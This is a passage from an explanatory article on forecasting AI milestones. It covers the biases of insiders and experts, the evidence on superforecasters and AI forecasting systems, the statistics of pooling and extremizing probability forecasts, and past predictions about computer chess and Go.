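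Increasing the share of insiders in a survey can have a modest effect on the average. If insiders give a milestone a 60% chance and everyone else gives it 20%, the average is 21.6% when insiders are 4% of the sample and 28% when they are 20%. Recruiting more insiders also may not be the right fix. If insiders at one company are more confident because they have all seen the same unreleased model, one honest employee can provide most of the information that fifty would. If they are more confident by temperament, recruiting more of them only adds answers shaped by the same temperament.

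Insiders' knowledge is also most useful for short-term forecasts. A company may test a model for months before releasing it and plan its computing power a few years ahead. This gives its staff an advantage in forecasting next year's benchmark results, but much less of one for a milestone in 2045. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, company leaders came closer than the other groups over 18 months, which fits this pattern. They may also have been lucky, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast.

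The strongest objection to insiders is that they have money at stake. Many own shares in their employer, and the value of those shares depends partly on investors believing that powerful AI is near. This can bias a forecast even if nobody lies, because someone whose savings depend on AGI has little reason to look hard for flaws in the argument that it is coming. An anonymous survey removes the motive to impress investors, but not the wishful thinking or the tendency of optimists to go into AI. A company that fears regulation may have the opposite incentive, to play down what its systems can do.

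Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. The heads may be exaggerating, or they may know more. Comparing their statements with anonymous answers from their own technical staff would help distinguish these explanations, because the staff see much of the same evidence but don't have to raise money.

Academic researchers usually have less at stake, though some have start-ups or consulting work. They also know the methods that companies have neglected, and older ones remember ideas that seemed certain to succeed and then stalled. But AI changes quickly, and academics see the changes late. An academic who answered ESPAI in December 2024 could use only publicly released models. Something besides technical knowledge also affects researchers' answers. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate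 degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

Economists' knowledge matters for milestones that depend on use, such as the share of working hours in which people get help from AI, but they have little to add about METR's time horizons. They know how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, and that a working invention may raise output only decades later. The main objection is that AI systems, unlike electric motors, might do much of the work of adapting a business to use them, which would make past delays a poor guide. Economists who expect gradual change and AI researchers who don't probably disagree mainly about whether AI can do that work.

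### Telling skill from luck

Superforecasters are the only group in the table chosen for their past accuracy. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who were later highly accurate on a platform run by the company Good Judgment.

Some people will always finish in the top 2%, even if everyone is guessing, so the test is whether they stay near the top. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, as described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

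It takes a surprisingly long record to show this kind of skill. Suppose Carla and Dev forecast the same questions, each with a true chance of 70%. Carla always says 70% and Dev always says 60%. When the event happens, her Brier score is better than his by 0.07, and when it doesn't, hers is worse by 0.13. On average she is ahead by only 0.01 per question. More generally, if the true chance is p and Dev is wrong by δ, Carla's average advantage is δ², but it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)). For her expected lead to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the number of questions has to be

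n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

With p at 70%, this gives the following numbers.

| Size of Dev's error | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 84 |
| 10 percentage points | 336 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,344 |

After only 38 questions, Dev would be ahead of Carla about one time in four, even though she knows the exact probability every time.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but AI milestones aren't. If a new training method works, it may raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. If luck has a correlation of ρ between each pair of questions, n questions provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 38 questions provide as much as about eight. A person with an excellent record on AI questions since 2023 may therefore owe it to a single correct judgment that progress would be fast.

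Experts disagree about how to interpret the superforecasters' poor record on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, some see their repeated underestimates since 2022 as a single correlated mistake and expect them to do better later. Others think the method is at fault. A good forecaster usually starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little for the present case. In AI, it may work better to reason from one big idea, such as the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data, although people who reason this way tend to do badly in other fields. The possibility that their usual method doesn't suit AI is the strongest objection to relying on superforecasters here, and a few more years of results should show which side is right.

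Those results will still be about short-range questions. One of the people behind the Persuasion Tournament, described below, told Big Think that it will take 10 to 20 years before anyone can begin to say whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range. Some habits, such as keeping one's probabilities consistent, ought to help at any range, but others might hurt at long range. Most things don't change much in six months, so short-range tournaments tend to reward people who bet on the status quo, and that instinct could make the dates they forecast for AI milestones too late.

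A little direct evidence comes from Tetlock and several colleagues (2023), who examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can improve long-range forecasts on some subjects. But borders and the list of nuclear-armed countries change slowly, and AI has changed quickly, so the finding may not apply to AI.

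### The Persuasion Tournament

If experts and superforecasters know different things, they might forecast better by talking to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, forecast nuclear, biological, AI and other risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

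Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's reasoning and made their final changes.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer, but questions about 2100 would be answered too late for that. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to understand the other side, but it doesn't directly reward being right. A false belief can get a perfect score if everyone shares it.

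The experts and superforecasters were still far apart on AI after four months of argument, which had barely changed either group's forecasts. The experts' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

If each side had treated the other's opinion as evidence, they should have moved closer together. The organisers suggest that people instead looked for support for what they already believed, because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation but also a simpler one, that they expected the danger to come later. Each side also had a reason to discount the other. Superforecasters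 could object that people who study AI risk tend to have chosen the subject because it worried them, and experts could object that superforecasters had only just started reading about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored both groups on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the groups equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The result gives no reason to prefer one group's view of 2100. It is also only weak evidence that the groups are equally good at forecasting AI, because the questions covered several subjects and a sample of 38 could hide a real difference in skill.

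In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), shows that the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected even the best ones to close only a small part of the gap.

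Both groups thought that AI would probably become extremely powerful by 2100. Their median probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also relatively close, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would change the world and how well people would adapt in the meantime. This means a panel recruited for its interest in AI risk may give earlier dates for some milestones than a panel of sceptics would, even if nobody asks about risk.

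### AI systems as forecasters

A chatbot's predicted date is not an additional expert opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's question about extinction. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements, since they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Averaging such an answer with ESPAI's result may therefore count ESPAI twice.

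Forecasting systems combine one or more language models with software that searches for news and data, compares arguments and revises the forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that such systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable". There could still be a difference too small to detect with that number of questions.

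On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. The scoring may also have favored the AI systems, because it gave the most points to forecasts that stayed closest to the truth for longest. A program can check the news every hour, which most people don't have time to do. Telling the Future compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

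Still, these systems make it much easier to build a long track record. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, answering the 1,344 questions in the table above is practical. Developers can also give a system only the information available at some past date and test it on events that have since happened. For short-range questions, we may soon know more about how skilled AI forecasters are than about how skilled most human experts are.

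It is less clear how well AI systems can answer conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. An example is how likely the eight-hour milestone is by the end of 2028 if the longest horizon is above five hours at the end of 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers consulted for the post expect gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

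Questions about causes are harder still. Suppose someone asks whether a law limiting the size of training runs would delay the milestone. A forecaster might correctly say that the milestone is more likely to come early if such a law passes, because governments would probably pass one only if AI was advancing alarmingly fast. That doesn't mean the law would speed AI up. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do in the real world.

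AI systems are too new to have a record on long-range forecasts. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has tested this properly. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove everything an AI knows about modern events and ask it to predict them. Making sure that no hint of those events remained in its training data would be difficult.

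AI systems have made the same mistake about AI progress as human superforecasters. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's researchers whether it would help to tell an AI forecaster to assume that people who expect very fast progress are right. They said it doesn't work, because the system raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what would follow from that assumption.

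## How several forecasts are combined into one

Suppose a forecaster wants a single starting estimate for METR's eight-hour milestone by the end of 2028. She finds 10% in a survey, 30% on a forecasting platform and 40% on a prediction market. These numbers are invented, and all three refer to the same event and date. The table shows three common ways to pool them. Each p is a probability, and each o is the corresponding odds, p / (1 − p).

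| Rule | Formula for n forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 27% |
| Median | the middle value | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o) | 24% |

For the last rule, the odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 2/3. Their product is about 0.032, and the cube root of that is 0.317. Converting these odds to a probability gives 0.317 / 1.317, or 24%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer, so the rule is also called logarithmic pooling.

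The rule uses odds because geometric means of probabilities don't add up to 100%. In this example, they would be 23% for the milestone arriving on time and 72% for it not arriving on time, a total of 95%. Using odds gives 24% and 76%.

### What each rule assumes

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the sources has the right probability but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a reader who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If she thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, her own probability has to be the mean, 5.5%.

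The geometric mean of odds treats forecasts as summaries of evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so it makes sense to average them by multiplication too. The order of pooling and updating then doesn't matter. Suppose a new METR result triples everyone's odds. If the three sources update first, they move to 25%, 56% and 67%, and pooling them gives 49%. Pooling first gives 24%, and tripling the pooled odds also gives 49%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 49% but pooling first gives 52%.

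An ideal reasoner would treat each forecast as evidence and update on it using Bayes' rule. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that geometric pooling can match this reasoner's answer under certain assumptions. When everyone starts from the same prior, averaging probabilities can match that answer only in trivial cases.

The median requires the least trust in any one forecast. It works well if most forecasters are roughly right and their errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the survey's 10% dropped to 1%, the median would still be 30%. That is useful if the 1% is a typo, but not if it comes from someone who knows that METR plans to stop publishing the measure. The median is also popular in AI forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of the individual forecasters' medians as the group's answer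 to each question.

On 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the mean. Its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). All three rules gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138 respectively, so the weighting improved accuracy more than the choice of rule did.

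### Answers near 0% and 100%

The rules differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, one forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%. The mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. Which result is better depends on whether the forecaster had good grounds for saying 0.1%. Someone who has studied the question closely may be able to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, but many people who type 0.1% only mean "very unlikely".

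The difference can change a decision. Suppose preparing for the milestone costs a company $1 million and saves it $40 million if the milestone arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2.5%. With forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the company should prepare if it uses their mean, which is about 5%, but not if it uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1%.

The odds rule fails if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so multiplying by it makes the pooled probability 0%, however many people disagree. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the formula gives no result.

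This rules out the plain version of the method for ESPAI. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many of the curves fitted to the other answers come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't tell the difference. Adamczewski also notes that computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below one. A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ stays above zero, but 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to exactly 1, so near-certain yes answers would count for more than equally confident no answers.

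A common fix is to limit extreme answers, for example by replacing every answer below 1% with 1% and every answer above 99% with 99%, which statisticians call winsorizing. The combined forecast then depends on the limit chosen. If a fourth source joined the invented example and gave 0%, its answer would become 1% under a 1% limit but 0.1% under a 0.1% limit.

| Lowest answer allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
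|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 4% |
| No limit | 0% |

The mean of the four forecasts is 20%, the same as the first row. Adamczewski found roughly the same match in the real survey data: for both HLMI and FAOL, averaging the probabilities gave about the same curve as the odds rule with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers such limits too strict, since the survey asked half of the respondents to name the years for a 10% and a 90% chance. It would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then treat anything beyond them as too extreme to believe. But he doesn't recommend a different limit for the headline result, because the choice is very subjective and greatly affects the answer.

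### Combining whole curves

Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive are cumulative distributions, which can be averaged vertically or horizontally. The vertical method, which ESPAI uses, averages the forecasts' probabilities for each year. The horizontal method averages the years in which the forecasts reach each probability.

Suppose Erin is sure the milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and Farid is sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2080. Each forecaster's curve rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% over their own range of years.

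| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Farid | 2062 | 2070 | 2078 |
| Averaging probabilities | 2032 | 2040 to 2060 | 2076 |
| Averaging years | mid-2046 | mid-2052 | mid-2058 |

When we average the probabilities, the combined curve reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2060, because during those years Erin's curve is at 100% and Farid's is at 0%. This average preserves their disagreement. Averaging the years instead produces a confident forecast that neither of them shares, with an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive between 2046 and 2058, a period that both rule out.

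The same overconfidence occurs with real experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report results for 33 expert panels in fields such as volcanoes and disease. For 18 of the panels, averaging the experts' values at each probability produced ranges that missed the truth so often that a standard statistical test rejected them.

Averaging years also fails in surveys such as ESPAI, where a few very large answers can move the average date hundreds of thousands of years into the future.

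With an odd number of people, taking the median gives the same curve in both directions. For example, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the people give 2050 at least 30%. The median date for 30% is 2050 or earlier under the same condition, because those are the people whose curves reach 30% by 2050. The same reasoning applies to any other year and probability. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem but had no proof. With an even number of people, the usual practice of averaging the two middle answers can make the two curves differ, as it does for Erin and Farid, but in a large survey the two middle answers are usually close together.

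When opinion splits into two camps of nearly equal size, a few people can change the median drastically. If 51 people give a milestone 2% and 49 people give it 98%, the median is 2% and the mean is 49%. If two people move from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98% while the mean rises only to 51%. ESPAI's answers about FAOL are split roughly this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

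### Why one analysis gives 2047 and another 2073

Adamczewski's combined curve for the 2023 survey uses the median and merges HLMI with FAOL, unlike the curves that Grace and colleagues published.

| Curve | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows come from his rerun of the original method. The rerun gives a 50% date of 2110 for FAOL, compared with the published 2116.

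The 26-year difference between the first and last rows comes almost entirely from merging HLMI and FAOL, rather than from using the median. When Adamczewski applied his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, their 50% dates came out very close to the published ones.

A rough calculation supports this. If we merge the two questions but keep the mean, the combined probability for any year is halfway between the first two curves, which is about 36% in 2051 and 65% in 2110. A straight line between those points crosses 50% around 2080. The real curve probably rises faster at first, so it should cross somewhat earlier, close to his 2073.

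The median matters more for the 80% date. Adamczewski's merged mean curve is at 65% in 2110, so it would reach 80% long after that, whereas his merged median curve reaches 80% in 2103. Merging moves this date later, but switching to the median moves it earlier by a larger amount. He found that the median always gives a more concentrated curve than the mean, with lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years. The 20% date moved 17 years later. Merging and switching to the median could both have contributed, since FAOL's curve starts later and the median curve starts low.

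More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight in the merged forecast. If every respondent had counted equally, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the merged date would have been earlier.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it gives the same result in both directions. He is more confident about showing how widely the experts differ. In his merged data, the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A forecaster who can add only one thing to the median date would probably learn more from one of those ranges than from a second kind of average.

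### Extremizing

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all fall between the lowest and highest forecast, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, each flip doubles the odds, which become 4 to 1, so the best combined answer is 4/5. Their forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

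Extremizing tries to recover the evidence that averaging loses. It raises the pooled odds to a power a above 1:

new odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

With separate flips, the pooled odds of 2 to 1 must be raised to the power of 2 to become 4 to 1. In the milestone example, raising the pooled odds of 0.317 to the power of 1.5 gives 0.178, which lowers the probability from 24% to about 15%.

The right power can vary even when the forecasters have seen separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip land heads, and both give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4, which corresponds to a power of about 1.6 instead of 2.

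*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) suggests that forecasters keep their probabilities close to 50% because they know they are missing information. Someone who has read one persuasive article may say 60% because she expects to find opposing arguments in others. If a hundred people have each read a different article and all say 60%, the group has reason to be much more confident than any one member.

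Their other reason is that forecasts near the ends of the scale have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a mistake can raise a forecast by at most 10 points but lower it by up to 90, so mistakes tend to pull the mean towards 50%. Pooling by the median or the odds largely removes this effect, but neither method corrects for people being too cautious.

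Baron and colleagues tested the idea on the first year of a forecasting tournament, in which almost 2,000 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the power that would have given the best average Brier score over 80 questions.

| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
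|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved every score. The less expert group needed more of it, as we would expect if each member knew a smaller part of what the group knew. After the correction, the less expert group's forecasts were better than the more expert group's. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the powers on the same questions they used for the scores. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also found that an extremized average of log odds beat the common pooling rules, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events.

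Other data are less encouraging. Baron and colleagues mention later cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already too extreme. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the average logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. A high power produces more confident mistakes, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

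Extremizing an AI forecast requires knowing which way to push it. The usual formula pushes away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that it should push away from the probability that everyone started with. For example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days. If several people with separate evidence all say 30% for tomorrow, each has found a reason to expect more rain than usual, so the combined forecast should be above 30%, but the usual formula would lower it because 30% is below 50%.

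We can extremize away from a starting probability with odds o₀ by dividing the pooled odds by o₀, raising the result to the power a, and multiplying by o₀ again. In the milestone example, a power of 1.5 changes the pooled 24% to 15% if everyone started from 50%, but to 35% if everyone started from 10%. There is no record of similar milestones to base the starting probability on, so a forecaster can't tell whether extremizing should raise or lower her 24%.

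### Weighting people by their past answers

The mean of 27% gives each source a third of the weight. If the forecaster instead gave the market 50% of the weight, the platform 30% and the survey 20%, the weighted mean would be 31%. The statistician Roger Cooke's "classical model" bases such weights on test results.

The organisers first ask experts calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values: a low one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a high one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. The range between the low and high values should therefore contain the truth 90% of the time.

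The expert then gets two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly as she did. For example, if the truth falls outside seven of her ten ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. Informativeness is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

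Suppose one expert scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.01 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.40 and 0.03, so the first expert gets 93% of the weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies that used this method on subjects from ice sheets to airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard test of calibration, but most studies had at least one who did. To test the weights, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of the calibration questions, scored the weighted combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

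They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts whose answers came from different people. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

Cooke was testing a method he invented, and there are other reasons for caution. The weighted combinations scored better because their ranges were narrower, while equal weights had slightly better statistical accuracy, at 0.54 compared with 0.43. The gain from weighting was also small in studies without a very well-calibrated expert. Weights can be unstable, too. In a study of sea-level rise, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100% across splits.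 In an earlier check by the decision researcher Robert Clemen, which Colson and Cooke describe, performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance.

A study in this database often has only about ten calibration questions, and it can take hundreds to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, as calculated in the previous section. But ten are enough to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow, and excluding them may help most.

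For AI milestones, organisers could use benchmark results due in the next few months as calibration questions. This seems worth doing for forecasts a year or two ahead, but skill at predicting near-term results may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Performance weighting requires a record of past answers. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, instead has each person give an answer and predict how many other people will agree with it. It then picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

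The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone else to say yes. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicts, so the method picks it even though it loses the vote.

If 40 out of 100 people said the milestone would arrive by the end of 2028, but the group had predicted on average that only 25 would say so, the method would choose "yes" against the majority. That could be right if the 40 include laboratory staff who have seen unpublished results and know that others haven't.

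Prelec and his colleagues found that the "surprisingly popular" method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Someone could already have known the answer to each of those questions, but nobody knows when an AI milestone will arrive. "Yes" could be surprisingly popular just because people who expect fast progress think they are a small minority. The basic version also picks an answer without estimating its probability. For AI forecasts, the method is probably more useful for detecting that some people may know something than for calculating a prior.

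### Sources that share their evidence

Forecasts of 10%, 30% and 40% from three sources are likely to err in the same direction, because all three groups watch the same METR charts and some people both forecast on a platform and trade on a market. Together, the three forecasts probably provide less information than three independent ones would.

The effect of this overlap can be calculated. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has variance

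σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This formula, which the previous section used for correlated questions, also applies to forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

The same m is also the power to use when extremizing. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so if the sources are worth m independent ones, the odds should be raised to the power m. (This is exact if each source's evidence is equally strong and has normally distributed noise, with the same correlation r between every pair.) The power of 1.5 used earlier is therefore right for three sources with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the pooled forecast for other correlations.

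| Correlation | Worth in independent sources | If everyone started from 50% | If everyone started from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 8% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 21% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |

If the sources were independent, the combined forecast would depend almost entirely on the starting probability. With a correlation of 0.8, it stays between 21% and 27%. Measuring the correlation would require many resolved questions that all three kinds of source had forecast, and there aren't yet enough of those about long-range AI milestones. Since the sources share so much evidence, a high correlation seems more likely than a low one, and leaving the 24% unchanged would be a sensible default.

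The overlap may also be uneven. Platform users can look up the market price before they forecast, and traders can look up the platform's median, but people who answered a survey 21 months ago could not have seen either of today's numbers. If the platform and the market are close to copies of each other, it makes sense to pool them first, which gives 35%, and then pool the result with the survey's 10%. The geometric mean of odds is then 20% instead of 24%, because the survey now has half the weight. Pooling in two steps is better if the survey contains separate information. If the survey is just out of date, the forecaster should reduce its weight instead.

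Adding more people of the same kind soon stops helping, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters, and adding more people could not raise that above ten. Adding sources whose errors are less related helps much more. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.5, a fourth source with the same overlap would raise the total from 1.5 independent sources to 1.6, while one whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.5.

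## How forecasts of chess, Go and other games turned out

Forecasts about games go back to the 1950s, and most of their target dates have passed, so we can check them, while a pooled forecast for 2040 can't be checked yet. Games also make a clear test because the rules decide who won.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years. It took four times as long, according to an article by one of the builders of IBM's Deep Blue, reposted on git.captnemo.in. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. It won two games, lost one and drew three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997).

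In 1968 David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that he wouldn't lose a match to a computer within ten years. He made the bet with two AI researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie (who surveyed computer scientists in 1972). Levy won, and then won a second bet that covered another five years. He recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he soon afterwards published a forecast that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997, which is the year it happened.

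Chess was a good subject for extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress at the usual rate.

Even so, the date of the milestone depends on its wording. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above her opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue's win didn't prove it was stronger than Kasparov overall. The top machine rating passed the top human one only in 2006, when the program Rybka had 2902 and Kasparov 2851. (The comparison is rough, because the two rating lists cover different pools of players.)

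A rating lead of 51 points means an expected score of 57%. If about half the games end in draws, the weaker player still wins a six-game match about one time in five. A forecast of 2000 would have been three years late for "beats the champion in a match" and six years early for "has the higher rating".

### Opinions about Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess. Soon after Deep Blue's win, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a reporter that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." A computer did so after 19 years, and the reporter then recalled the remark in an article carried by the Deccan Herald.

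Levy, who had been right about chess, expected a Go program of world-champion strength around 2035. He thought the main obstacle was that strong Go players can't explain their judgement. They say one side's stones have "better shape" but can't define shape for a programmer.

Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it would take about ten years for a program to beat the best human players. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, published in early 2016 when Google DeepMind announced its program of that name, experts had predicted that this would take at least another ten years. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* also gives a decade as the expected wait.

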